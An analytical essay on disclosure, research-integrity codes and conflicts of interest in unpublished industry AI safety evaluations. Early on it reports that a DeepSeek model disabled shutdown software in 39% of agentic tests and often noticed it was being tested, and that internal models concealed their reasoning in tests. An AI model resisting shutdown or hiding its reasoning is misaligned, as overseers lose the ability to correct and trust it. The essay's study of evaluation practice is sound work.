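# Research-Integrity and Disclosure Norms for Unpublished Industry AI Safety Evaluations

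## Unpublished safety evaluations and the parties to them

Companies that build advanced AI models test them for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour, mostly before release, and sometimes bring in outsiders to do the same. These tests, called safety evaluations, aim to find out whether a model can or would cause serious harm, or whether the safeguards around it work. The companies publish some results and withhold others, wholly or in part, and nobody outside knows how many they withhold. In academic science and medicine, integrity codes, conflict-of-interest rules and duties to publish limit what the holder of an unwelcome result may do with it. How far similar limits apply to an AI company depends on who ran the test, who paid for it and what those parties agreed.

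### What a safety evaluation is

NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* explains that evaluators typically give a model a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses. Some tests measure ability in areas such as hacking or biology. Others look for misconduct such as lying, or examine the company's own safety procedures. Business Standard describes red-teaming, in which testers try to get past a model's safeguards with misleading instructions, role-play and repeated questioning.

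In October 2026, Fangcun AI, a safety group in Beijing, tested a new model from the Chinese company DeepSeek as an agent, a system that carries out a task of many steps on its own. Fangcun warned the model that it was about to be shut down. According to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of these tests, but in 2% when Fangcun explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. A reader who saw only the 2% figure would think much better of the model than one who saw both. Fangcun added that the model often appeared to recognise that it was being tested, so both rates may be different in ordinary use.

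Results also depend on elicitation, the effort an evaluator makes to bring out a model's full ability. An evaluator who is short of time or tries only a few approaches may miss what a determined misuser would find later. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) holds that most AI risk evaluations tend to underestimate the worst case. Readers therefore can't tell whether a reassuring result comes from a safe model or a weak test unless they know the method.

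Many developers publish a safety framework, a policy stating which dangers they test for and how they will respond to given results. If a model is very capable at hacking or biology, the developer may make it refuse certain requests from the general public. If it lies or does things nobody assigned to it, the developer may disclose the behaviour or postpone the release. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described to NPR a cycle of testing, fixes and more testing, after which the developer decides whether to release the model. No single result settles that decision. In a statement quoted in the 2025 Tom's Guide article *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development*, OpenAI said it uses its evaluations as "one part of our decision-making about model safety and deployment". The same alarming score could precede a cancelled launch, a delay,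 or a release with extra safeguards, so an outsider who knows only that the model was released cannot infer the score.

Most of what the public learns about a developer's safety evaluations comes from the system card, the document in which the developer reports its tests of a model, usually at release.

### Developer, sponsor and evaluator

An evaluation involves three roles. The developer builds the model. The sponsor pays for the evaluation or supplies resources for it, such as computing power or access to the model. The evaluator designs the test, runs it and interprets the results.

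In an in-house evaluation, one company fills all three roles. Its staff test its own model, on its own budget, and report to managers who want to sell the model. Business Standard noted in November 2026 that much safety testing is still done this way. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which a group of academics wrote at the request of the state's governor, calls this first-party evaluation.

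A commissioned evaluation is one that an outside body runs under an agreement with the developer. Bommasani and colleagues call such bodies second-party contractors, but "contractor" suggests a fee, and often there is none. METR, a nonprofit that tests what models can do without supervision, lists its September 2026 evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 as a partnership in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. NPR found that METR told readers of one of its reports that it takes no payment from AI companies apart from access to their products without having to pay for all the computing power it uses. This arrangement still makes the developer the sponsor. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) says that the developer controls the terms whether or not it pays. For example, SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests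 models' abilities in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine the Astra model before its release but got four. The voluntary standard that SecureBio follows says that an independent evaluation often needs at least twenty.

Embedded assessment is a newer form of commissioned work in which outsiders work inside the developer with employee-like access. Anthropic and OpenAI committed to it in September 2026, and Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first partner.

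A fully independent evaluation has no sponsorship from the developer. Fangcun, for example, said that DeepSeek gave it no money, no free computing and no access beyond the public interface for its evaluation. Bommasani and colleagues call such work third-party evaluation and say its strengths are the large number of people willing to do it, their diversity, and their freedom from commercial and contractual ties to the developer. However, evaluators who use only the public interface can test the model only as the company sells it, with its safeguards on, and only after the company has decided to release it. Even this testing can depend on whether the company allows it. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their models and found that six had terms of service that restrict benchmarking or could plausibly extend to it.

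The term "third-party" is used loosely, which causes a good deal of confusion. NPR applies it to Accenture's embedded team, and METR writes that its partnerships with developers pilot third-party arrangements, but both are second-party under the California definition. *FLARE-AI* (2026) treats the three categories as points on a spectrum of independence. This is probably more accurate, since an evaluator that receives free computing and chooses its own methods is more independent than a paid contractor but less independent than Fangcun. A reader who sees "third-party testing" in a system card has to ask the questions that Bommasani and colleagues want answered in every case: how much time and access the outsiders had, whether the developer paid them, and whether anything limited what they could disclose.

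Independent evaluators do not need permission to publish their findings. Withheld results come overwhelmingly from in-house and commissioned evaluations, where the developer either has sole possession of the results or has some say over their release.

### Degrees of non-publication

"Unpublished" covers several situations, and they differ in how much an outsider can find out.

In the most extreme cases, outsiders do not know whether an evaluation exists. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* noted in 2025 that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published any information about safety tests, and that during those weeks it was unclear whether Google had tested the model at all. OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1. Not knowing is close to normal for models that a company uses internally but has not released. The public heard about some safety tests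 of internal models because people talked to a reporter at the news site Axios. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*, Axios drew on more than two dozen sources for its account of models that had concealed their reasoning in those tests.

Sometimes the company, or someone close to it, confirms that tests took place but doesn't give the results. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card, Dan Hendrycks, who advises the company on safety, told critics that it had run "dangerous capability evals". Fortune's *xAI's newest model, Grok 4, is missing a key safety report* notes that he gave no details of the results. His statement therefore didn't show whether the tests had found serious dangers.

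More often the public gets a summary with a score or a conclusion but little about how the evaluator reached it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) compared what twelve developers promise in their safety frameworks. Anthropic had the highest mark for openness about results, 77%, and it promised the public summaries. A summary may be fair, but without the method an outside expert cannot judge the elicitation behind it.

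An evaluator may also write a full report from which the developer removes material. OpenAI says it usually removes confidential information, and Anthropic reserves the right to comment on and approve its new outside evaluators' reports, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль вместо безопасности*, citing Reuters. How far such rights should go is disputed. A redacted report can still be far more informative than a summary if readers can see where material was removed.

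Finally, a developer may give a result only to a government. According to the comparison of twelve frameworks, Google DeepMind aimed to inform the appropriate authorities if a model reached one of its danger thresholds and posed a material risk to public safety, but did not commit to publishing its results. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, lists "regulator-only notification" and having no policy as separate answers in its *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025). The two look the same to the public, but with regulator-only notification, an official who could act on the result has it.

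These situations can overlap. The same result may go to a government in full and to the public as a single paragraph, or be published months after customers have started using the model. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed reporting format, therefore has evaluators state who received results and at what stage, and whether they tested earlier versions of the model without reporting those tests.

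### How much goes unpublished

The best current measure concerns Chinese companies. SemiAnalysis, a research firm in California, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers, among them Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and DeepSeek, released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. The Indian Express reported the outcome:

| SemiAnalysis's finding | Releases | Share of 857 |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety result matched to the specific model | 31 | 3.6% |
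| Such a result available at or before launch (included in the 31) | 9 | 1.1% |
| No safety disclosure found | 813 | 94.9% |

The remaining 13 releases presumably came with some safety information that fell short of a matched result.

SemiAnalysis counted only specific results tied to a named model, on matters such as harmful output, privacy, dangerous capabilities or resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards). A summary without numbers could qualify if it gave a substantive conclusion, but a general statement that the company had evaluated the model did not. DeepSeek, for instance, states in its public documents that it carries out safety evaluations and adversarial tests, which by itself does not meet the standard.

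The counting method lowers the percentage. Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) explains that the 857 comprise 741 product models and 116 research models, and that SemiAnalysis did not extend a flagship's result to its other sizes and versions. A company that published thorough tests of one flagship and shipped nine smaller variants would score one in ten. SemiAnalysis warned against using these figures to rank the companies by safety, because the companies name and divide their versions differently. It also stressed that finding no result does not prove that no test took place. SemiAnalysis also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published dangerous-capability tests spanning cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks, a finding that is harder to attribute to counting rules.

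SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for US developers, and no release-by-release count of them seems to exist. The closest substitute is Abraham and Bucknall's study of nine companies. Seven publish quantitative safety metrics, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI; the two that do not are Mistral, which is French, and DeepSeek. That share is much higher than 3.6%, but it counts companies, and a company can publish metrics for one model while skipping the card for another, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.1. Abraham and Bucknall also found that none of the nine lets an outsider verify that the model it serves to customers is the one it tested. One rater scored the companies, and a co-author then audited the evidence.

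The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared flagship models in July 2025 and found ten or more biological and chemical evaluations reported for Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and none for DeepSeek's R1. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, read 186 release reports from developers in many countries for results on bias, privacy, environmental impact and similar matters, and judged the reporting sparse and often superficial. They did not cover biosecurity, but their interviews with developers are relevant to it because they suggest that companies give such disclosures low priority unless these help to sell the product or comply with a rule.

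All of these counts are based on public information, so we can't use them to determine how many evaluations the companies ran, which is the most important number. The 3.6% is the share of releases with a published result, not a share of tests.

### A hypothetical biology case

Suppose a developer is about to release a new model. Its staff run an evaluation, and the result suggests that the model gives novices substantial help with a biological weapon. The company judges its safeguards sufficient and releases the model without publishing the result.

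The first half of this story is plausible. The *Singapore Consensus* records that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all warned publicly in 2025 that, based on their evaluations, they could not rule out harmful biological, chemical or cyber capabilities in their models. The invented company, by contrast, keeps quiet. Transformer complained in 2025 that a model of this kind could go on sale without the public or politicians knowing.

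The company may have been truthful, and it may be right about its safeguards. It could publish a system card with accurate figures but report only tests of the model with the safeguards switched on. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, singles out this practice because it makes a model look less dangerous than it would be once somebody found a jailbreak. The company could also argue that publication would show potential attackers which model to try.

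Biosecurity experts, customers and rival developers whose models may have the same ability could all use the result. In this version none of them has it, and the company, the only party that earns money from the release, alone judges that the safeguards are sufficient. If an outside body had run the test under an agreement with the company, at least one other organisation would know the result, and much would depend on whether the agreement allowed that organisation to disclose it.

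## What research-integrity codes require and whom they bind

Research-integrity codes set out what honest research involves, and some come with a procedure for investigating suspected breaches. Academies, universities, funders and governments wrote them mainly for academic science. If a university laboratory had run the test in the hypothetical biology case, these codes would have limited what it could do with the result. Several codes condemn withholding results in terms broad enough to cover a safety evaluation, but hardly any bind an AI company.

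### Six codes compared

The broadest code is *The European Code of Conduct for Research Integrity* (2023), from ALLEA, a federation of national academies. It defines research as the quest for knowledge through systematic study, thinking, observation and experimentation. It covers private as well as publicly funded work and names industry as a place where research happens. Its "results" include data, code and software as well as publications, so a log of a model's answers to questions about pathogens would count.

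The European Code classes omitting or suppressing results without justification as falsification, which together with fabrication (inventing data) and plagiarism makes up the traditional core of research misconduct. Its longer list of unacceptable practices also includes withholding data or results without justification and letting sponsors endanger unbiased reporting. Both rules on withholding apply only when it is unjustified. ALLEA tells researchers to respect confidentiality when it is "legitimately required" but doesn't explain who decides what is legitimate. It also says research should develop independently of commissioning parties and economic interests, so a developer that withheld results to avoid helping terrorists would have a much better case than one that did so to protect a launch.

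The Netherlands is replacing its 2018 code with a version that takes effect on 1 January 2027 and keeps the same core principles (Bergshoeff, 2026, *Nieuwe gedragscode voor wetenschap benadrukt ‘eigenheid en autonomie’*). Under the consultation draft, *Conceptversie NGWI 2026* (2025), researchers may accept only commissions that they can carry out under the code's standards. They must disclose the role of sponsors and other interested parties, and make written agreements with outside partners on matters such as ownership and transparency. They must also be open about leaving out data that they collected under the research plan if those data could lead to different conclusions. Of the standards in the six codes, this last one best fits a partly published safety evaluation.

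The Dutch draft also requires researchers to be independent of their own institution's interests. They must disclose any limit on that independence and consider its possible effects. Integrity codes mostly address outside pressure on a university, but in an in-house evaluation the pressure comes from the employer. The draft also requires clear agreements with sponsors on whether data will become public, though an agreement that plainly keeps the data secret would meet that particular duty. It does not oblige universities to secure a right to publish.

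The UK's Concordat to Support Research Integrity is an agreement among research funders and universities. Its 2019 edition, which the signatories revised in 2025, lists suppressing relevant results or data as misconduct. It also lists using non-disclosure agreements to silence people inappropriately after an allegation.

The Singapore Statement on Research Integrity (2010), which is unrelated to the Singapore Consensus on AI safety, came out of a world conference on research integrity. Under it, researchers should share findings openly and promptly once they have had the chance to establish priority and ownership claims. A company could interpret "ownership" broadly to justify withholding findings, but it would hardly need to, since the Statement is expressly not a regulation.

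Of the six, only the US federal rule on research misconduct, 42 CFR Part 93, is law. It applies to institutions that seek or receive research money from the Public Health Service, a group of agencies that includes the National Institutes of Health.

The Code of Ethics (2018) of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, applies whether or not the work is research. Under it, computing professionals should fully disclose a system's capabilities, limitations and potential problems to "the appropriate parties", report signs of risks that might cause harm, and take extraordinary care over the risks of machine-learning systems. The ACM meant the code for people such as an engineer who tests models at an AI company. But the appropriate party may be her manager, so she can satisfy much of the code without telling the public anything.

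| Code | What it covers | Withheld results | Sponsor's influence | Whom it binds | Who investigates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Code (2023) | Any systematic quest for knowledge, public or private | A violation if unjustified; can be falsification | Must not endanger unbiased reporting | Bodies that adopt it; EU-funded projects | The researcher's institution |
| Dutch code (2025 draft) | Basic to applied research at endorsing institutions | Researcher must disclose omitted data that could change the conclusions | Researcher must disclose it; terms in writing | Endorsing institutions, mostly universities and public institutes | The institution; a national board gives second opinions |
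| UK Concordat (2019 edition) | Research in all disciplines | Suppressing relevant results is misconduct | Researcher must declare competing interests | Research employers, through funders' conditions | The employer |
| Singapore Statement (2010) | Research, without a definition | Researcher should share findings promptly | Researcher should disclose conflicts | Nobody | Nobody in particular |
| US rule, 42 CFR Part 93 | Systematic studies, including evaluations, related to biology or health | Falsification if the omission makes the record inaccurate | No provision in this rule | Institutions with Public Health Service research funding | The institution, under a federal office |
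| ACM Code (2018) | Computing work of any kind | Full disclosure to "appropriate parties" | Member should disclose conflicts | ACM members | The ACM's ethics committee |

A company can become bound by some of these codes by endorsing them or by accepting research funding. Private companies may endorse the Dutch draft, though its founding signatories are all academic or public research bodies. ALLEA notes that the European Commission recognises the European Code as the primary standard for EU-funded research, so a developer that joined an EU-funded project would presumably have to follow the code in that project. This obligation would not cover tests the developer funded itself before a launch.

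### Falsification by omission

Every report leaves something out, so a workable rule has to distinguish ordinary editing from deceit. The US rule does this most precisely, by defining falsification to include "omitting data or results such that the research is not accurately represented" in the research record. An investigator therefore has to determine whether the record would mislead a reader about the research.

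Fangcun's shutdown tests of the DeepSeek model are an example. If Fangcun had published only the 2% rate, from the runs with an explicit instruction to allow the shutdown, and left out the 39%, its report could have been entirely true and still have misrepresented the research. If a software fault had spoiled a third set of runs, leaving them out would have been harmless, provided that Fangcun had a sound reason to think they were worthless.

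A misleading omission counts as misconduct under the US rule only if the researcher acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, which excludes honest error. The institution must prove misconduct by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that it is more likely than not. The conduct must also depart significantly from the accepted practices of the relevant research community, a condition that would be awkward to apply to AI. Clinical researchers broadly know what a trial report should contain, but sparse reporting is common in AI evaluation, so an accused researcher could argue with some justification that she had followed common practice. Reporting standards such as STREAM would weaken that defence if most evaluators came to follow them.

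A laboratory that obtains an alarming result, files it accurately and publishes nothing does not seem to have falsified anything under the US definition. Its files are part of the research record and are correct, and nobody has received a false account. A researcher who publishes half of her results therefore runs a greater risk under this definition than one who publishes none. The European Code covers such a laboratory too, because its definition of falsification includes suppressing results and doesn't require an inaccurate record.

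Under the version of the US rule that institutions have had to apply since January 2026, the research record consists of data or results that embody the facts resulting from scientific inquiry. The rule's open-ended list of examples includes raw data, laboratory notebooks, progress reports, manuscripts and online content, so a system card that reports experimental results on a company's website easily fits the definition. But the rule defines research as concerning biological causes, diseases, treatments and related matters, which could plausibly cover a test of whether a model helps novices with a pathogen but not a test of hacking. The rule also applies only to work linked to Public Health Service funding, so a private developer's system card falls outside it even where the content would qualify.

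The definition is still a useful standard. In the biology case, the developer reports only tests run with safeguards on. If it states in its system card, without qualification, that the model gives novices no substantial help, the missing result makes the card inaccurate. If it discloses that it also tested the model without safeguards and is withholding the result, readers know what is missing, and the card is accurate as far as it goes. The case is harder if the developer correctly labels its figures "safeguards on" and never mentions the other test. An investigator who took "the research" to mean only the reported test would find nothing wrong, while one who took it to mean the developer's whole examination of biological risk would find a serious omission. The second reading is probably better for a system card, since readers consult it to learn how the developer tested the model.

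### Research or product testing

A developer could answer that none of this applies because a safety evaluation isn't research. On this view, a company that checks what its model will tell people about pathogens is testing a product, as a carmaker does when it crashes its own cars. It wants to decide whether to release the model and with what safeguards, not to add to general knowledge. The definition of research used in the Research Excellence Framework, which grades British university research, gives this argument some support because it excludes routine testing and routine analysis of materials, components and processes. If evaluations are routine testing, the relevant obligations come from product-safety law and the company's contracts, and have little to do with scientists' views on openness.

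Many evaluations are not routine, however, and developers present them as science. In *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), OpenAI reported a randomized controlled experiment with 50 biology experts and 50 students. Participants worked on tasks connected with creating a biological threat, some with the internet alone and others with the internet and GPT-4. Average accuracy on a ten-point scale was 0.88 points higher for experts with GPT-4 and 0.25 points higher for students with it, but neither difference was statistically significant. Google DeepMind researchers likewise published *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024) as a paper, with tests of persuasion, hacking and other abilities in Gemini models.

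The codes' wording favours this reply. The US definition of research explicitly mentions evaluations, and the European definition has no exception for work with a commercial purpose. Under the Dutch draft, researchers should use only scientifically validated technologies, but research that aims to develop, test or validate a technology is exempt because the technology is the object of study. This exemption implies that testing a technology can be research.

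Whether an evaluation counts as research cannot depend on whether the company published it. Otherwise, a company could escape the rule against withholding results by withholding them. The British definition avoids this problem because it also includes confidential reports.

It makes more sense to judge whether an evaluation is research by how the evaluator designed it. A developer that reruns a fixed set of questions on each new version of a model to check for changes is doing something close to routine testing. A study of whether novices get real help with a weapon has no known answer and requires judgement about method throughout, so it is research wherever it takes place. Public claims are another reason to apply the codes. A company that tells customers and legislators that its evaluations show a low risk is asking them to treat the results as evidence. If it reports those results selectively,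 it misleads them much as a selective journal article misleads scientists.

So the reply is more convincing than the objection, at least for the evaluations that matter most. It changes less for developers than for universities, because a company can accept that its evaluation is research and still answer to none of the bodies that enforce the codes. The Dutch draft applies its standards to researchers' advisory reports only as far as one can reasonably demand, so a university group that gives a developer its evaluation as confidential advice may have a looser duty than a group that does identical work and calls it a study.

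### The biology case with three different evaluators

The facts stay the same in each version: an alarming result, a release with safeguards, and no publication of the result.

*A company employee runs the test.* The European Code's description of good practice fits her work, and suppressing the result without justification would violate it. But her employer has not adopted the code, and no outside body can investigate her under it. The Dutch code does not bind a company that hasn't endorsed it, and the US rule does not apply without the relevant federal funding. If she belongs to the ACM, its code says she should report the danger to the appropriate parties, and she has arguably done so by telling her managers. The ACM also asks members to keep confidences unless they are evidence that somebody has broken the law or the code, and even then to disclose them only to the appropriate authorities.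 If the managers do nothing, the ACM accepts that whistleblowing may be necessary, but it cannot protect her from dismissal. The heaviest penalty it could impose on her for staying silent is expulsion, and it cannot penalize a colleague who never joined.

*A university group runs the test under contract.* The group now has enforceable duties, though how strictly they can be enforced depends on what it did. Suppose a Dutch group publishes a paper on the model with safeguards but omits the alarming result found without them. It has breached the standard on unreported data, and the omission may amount to falsification, which the Dutch draft defines to include removing results without explicit justification. The university can investigate and punish the researchers.

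Suppose instead that the group publishes nothing because its contract gives the company the final say over publication. The researchers could argue that they did justice to the results in their report to the company and that confidentiality is a valid reason for not making them public, which the draft accepts in principle. A critic would reply that they should not have accepted the commission on those terms, because the draft forbids commissions that researchers cannot carry out according to its standards. Either argument might succeed, because the draft requires researchers to give good reasons for keeping part of their work inaccessible, and a committee would have to decide whether the client's insistence is a good reason. (Medical journals have their own rules on such contracts.) The European Code also asks all partners in a collaboration to agree formally on what they submit for publication,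 and a developer that counted as a partner could use this requirement to delay a paper.

If the company alone funded an American group's project, the federal misconduct rule would not apply, and the Office of Research Integrity would have no authority over it. But many universities apply the federal definitions to all their research, regardless of who funds it, so the group might still have to answer to its own institution. A British group would answer to its employer under the Concordat.

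A university in any of these countries can punish a researcher who let a sponsor suppress a result, but it cannot discipline the sponsoring company, which can keep the result unpublished.

It is least settled whether the codes apply when a non-profit evaluator runs the test. The European Code describes the non-profit's research as well as it describes a university's, but the codes rely on universities and funders for enforcement, and an independent non-profit may have neither above it. A grant from a public funder could bring a particular project under one of the codes, as could a university affiliation, to a limited extent. The Dutch draft covers guest and part-time researchers only insofar as they take part in the institution's research or publish under its name, and a professor who advises the non-profit privately does neither.

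The remaining constraints are mostly the evaluator's own standards and its wish for a good reputation. SecureBio, for instance, had four days with OpenAI's Astra, and its voluntary standard gave no outsider the power to insist on more. A non-profit could commit publicly to the European Code and appoint an outside committee to hear complaints. This would be a real improvement at a modest cost, but the non-profit would still need a contract that allowed it to honour the commitment.

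### How a misconduct complaint works

Where enforcement exists, it usually starts with a complaint. Suppose a former member of the Dutch group believes that her colleagues published the reassuring result and left out the alarming one.

She first writes to the university, whose rules may well let people with no connection to it complain too. At Maastricht, for example, anyone may file a written complaint about a suspected breach (Universiteit Maastricht, *Jaarverslag 2025 Commissie Wetenschappelijke Integriteit*, 2026). The *Country Report Netherlands* from ENRIO, the European network of research integrity offices, gives a time limit for complaints of ten years in principle, with exceptions. The US rule generally covers the previous six years.

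The university then checks whether the complaint is specific enough and concerns research integrity. It would probably dismiss a complaint at this stage if it only disputed the group's choice of statistical test, because honest error and differences of opinion are not misconduct.

If the complaint passes, the US rule requires the institution to take custody of the relevant records early, before anyone can alter them. In the biology case, these would include the prompts, the model's answers, the scoring sheets and the correspondence with the developer. Some of this material may exist only on the developer's servers, which the university has no right to search. A university could write a right of access to the records into the contract in advance.

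American institutions investigate an allegation in two stages, an inquiry to decide whether the evidence warrants a full investigation and then the investigation itself. The current rule allows 90 days for the inquiry and 180 for the investigation before the institution has to justify a delay. The investigators interview witnesses, and the accused researchers see the draft report and may comment on it. ALLEA sets out similar principles for Europe. Investigators presume the accused innocent, give them full details of the allegation, declare any conflicts of interest and keep the proceedings confidential. The university must also protect the career of a complainant who acted in good faith.

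In the Netherlands, a committee advises the university's board, which reaches a preliminary decision. Either side can then turn to LOWI, the national board for research integrity. According to ENRIO, LOWI examines whether there was a violation and whether the university followed its procedure, and it can propose a new or additional investigation. Its opinion is advisory, so the university's board can reject it. Under the Dutch draft, institutions should help make past rulings accessible and mention any case in which a board rejected such advice.

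This second opinion is justified because a university that investigates its own staff has a reputation to protect and, in this case, has also earned a fee from the developer. Academic self-regulation is therefore less independent than it may appear from outside, and LOWI only partly makes up for this.

A researcher found to have committed misconduct may lose her job. In the United States, the Office of Research Integrity reviews the institution's findings, and the government can bar the researcher from federal funding for a period, though she has the right to contest the finding. If the investigation clears her, she should get help restoring her reputation.

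Much of this has no counterpart in an AI company. The company may run a hotline for staff, but a biosecurity expert at another institution who suspects that a system card omits a result has no right to an investigation. No integrity code obliges the company to preserve its test records and show them to an investigator. Its internal investigators would be employees and may own shares in the company. If they declared this conflict, as ALLEA requires, the company would struggle to find other employees without one. A dissatisfied complainant has no body like LOWI to turn to. An employee who complains has whatever protection whistleblower statutes and her contract give her.

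A developer could supply some of these missing parts by endorsing a code such as the Dutch one and setting up a committee of outsiders, but the committee might be unable to investigate the person who decided what to publish. The Dutch draft provides a procedure for complaints only against individual researchers, not against institutions or people who are not researchers. This restriction does limited harm in a university, where researchers usually decide for themselves what to publish. In an AI company, the scientist who ran the biology test may have written an honest internal report and argued for publishing it, but an executive may have decided against it. The committee could investigate the scientist but would have no procedure for a complaint against the executive.

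## Conflicts of interest between evaluators and developers

A person can have a conflict of interest without having done anything wrong. MIT's *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Research Policy* (2025) defines a conflict as any situation in which financial or other personal considerations could compromise a researcher's judgement in designing, conducting or reporting research. An evaluator who owns shares in a developer has a conflict even if they publish a damaging result about its model, while one who invents data out of laziness has committed misconduct but may have no conflict. A finding of misconduct requires proof of what somebody did and intended, whereas a contract or share register can reveal a conflict before the evaluation begins.

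AIS (2026), an association of information-systems researchers, also distinguishes actual conflicts from perceived ones, which depend on how observers see the researcher's position. Perceived conflicts are a particular problem for unpublished evaluations because readers who cannot check the results have to decide how much to trust the people who saw them.

### What evaluators stand to gain or lose

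The most obvious conflict of interest arises when a developer pays its evaluator. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* compares paid AI evaluation with credit rating before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid agencies to rate the securities the banks were selling. A bank that failed to get the top rating from one agency could try another, and securities built on risky mortgages carried top ratings until the housing market collapsed. An AI developer could likewise try different evaluators until it got a favorable result. Even an evaluator whose fee does not depend on its findings may hope that the developer will hire it again.

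Free access and computing credits can create the same pressure as a fee. A grant or investment from the developer can too, especially if it funds the evaluator's general work and the evaluator would have to lay off staff without it.

An evaluator's staff can have interests that their employer doesn't share. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) points out that some evaluators will come from AI companies, and that former employees usually have to wait before they can sell their shares. Others may hope for a job at the developer. Friendships can also create conflicts of interest. According to NPR, METR disclosed in one report that it worked from a research centre that also hosted AI company staff, and that some people on the project had close personal relationships with company employees.

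An evaluator may also have other business with the developer. Accenture staff are to evaluate Anthropic's models from inside the company, while Accenture also works with another part of Anthropic to promote its AI tools to businesses. NPR found that neither company's press release about the evaluation mentioned the potential conflict. Accenture may keep the two teams apart, but it would still lose revenue if a harsh evaluation deterred customers.

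These interests all favour leniency, but rivalry between developers can favour harshness. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models and published the results, and each stood to gain commercially from faults in the other's product. A developer that sponsors a test for the whole industry also has an interest in how its competitors score.

Prior commitments about AI risk are harder to classify. METR states that humanity could lose control of AI systems more capable than people and that the world needs early warnings. Someone who joined an evaluator because of this belief might read an ambiguous result as a sign of danger, and donors who share the belief might reward her for it. Someone convinced that talk of catastrophe is hype would be biased in the other direction. *Key Institutional Considerations* also reports a concern that evaluators and company staff move in the same circles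 and think alike about risk, so both may overlook the same problems.

Lisa Bero and Quinn Grundy argued in *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* (2016), an article about medical research, that researchers' beliefs should be treated separately from financial conflicts of interest. Every researcher has beliefs, and treating the two alike makes financial conflicts look equally unavoidable. This seems right for AI as well. An evaluation organization can require its staff to sell their shares in AI developers, but it can't sensibly exclude everyone with an opinion about AI risk. It can instead put people with different opinions on the same team and publish enough of its method for critics to check its interpretation of the results.

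### Apollo, METR and RAND

Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, charges for its work. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) explains that it generally asks clients for a fair market rate because it wants evaluation to develop into an established industry in which evaluators earn a proper income. It then sets four rules:

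- It refuses work if the pay depends on the outcome.
- It refuses other grants or investments from organisations that it evaluates or expects to evaluate.
- It recuses anyone with a financial interest in an organisation from that evaluation.
- It declines work that would result in a misrepresentation of its research or results.

The first two rules address the most direct ways of buying a result. The second also stops a developer from adding a large donation to a modest fee. None of the four addresses the incentive to win repeat business, which must be strong for a company with only a handful of possible clients. The published rules also don't limit how much of Apollo's income may come from one developer or require a waiting period before its staff can join one. Apollo describes them as only some details of an internal policy, which may go further.

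METR, by contrast, refuses payment for its risk assessments and cannot accept donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. Its income comes from foundations, individual donors and the UK's AI Security Institute, with a small part from a contract with the European AI Office. However, developers give METR free computing, which it uses for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations, so they also subsidize work unrelated to testing a particular model. METR's policy is to reduce conflicts where it can and disclose the rest in its reports.

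RAND, an American research institute, has a procedure for conflicts of interest that its authors could not avoid. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) recommends more red-teaming and evaluation, and some of its authors work for Irregular, a company that sells these services to AI developers and governments. The paper discloses that Irregular could profit if people followed its advice, that two of the authors own part of the company, and that Irregular's researchers helped design the interviews and workshop behind the recommendations.

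RAND chose reviewers with no financial interest in organisations that the recommendations could affect, and gave them the full conflict-of-interest disclosure before they began. It asked them whether the method could systematically favour the conflicted authors and whether the evidence supported the recommendations. The paper is a policy agenda, but the procedure would suit a safety evaluation equally well. Reviewers could ask whether the choice of tests, or the time spent on elicitation, favoured the developer.

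RAND's reviewers saw the paper only after the interviews were over, so they could criticize the design but not change it. Gekker and colleagues also cite research that knowing about conflicts sharpens reviewers' scrutiny, but there is less evidence for the procedure than they imply. *Effect of Revealing Authors' Conflicts of Interests in Peer Review* (John et al., 2019) reports a randomized trial of 1,480 manuscripts at an emergency-medicine journal. Reviewers who received the authors' disclosures gave much the same ratings as those who did not. Pointed questions like RAND's may work better than disclosure alone, but the trial did not test them.

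### Dependence on access

METR refuses money from developers, which removes one way they could put pressure on it, but they can still withhold access to their models. Its website lists 22 risk assessments since 2023, of which 19 were partnerships with developers. The other three, done without company involvement, covered models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba that anyone could download. METR needs a company's permission to assess a model kept on the company's own servers, especially one that has not been released.

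An evaluator can replace a lost client with another client or a donor, but only the developer can give it access to an unreleased model. A developer annoyed by a report could invite a different evaluator next time without breaking any contract. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) adds that researchers who probe models without an invitation risk losing access or facing legal threats. METR acknowledged the problem in a disclosure quoted by NPR, writing that its work with non-public models and its free computing encourage "a cordial relationship with AI companies".

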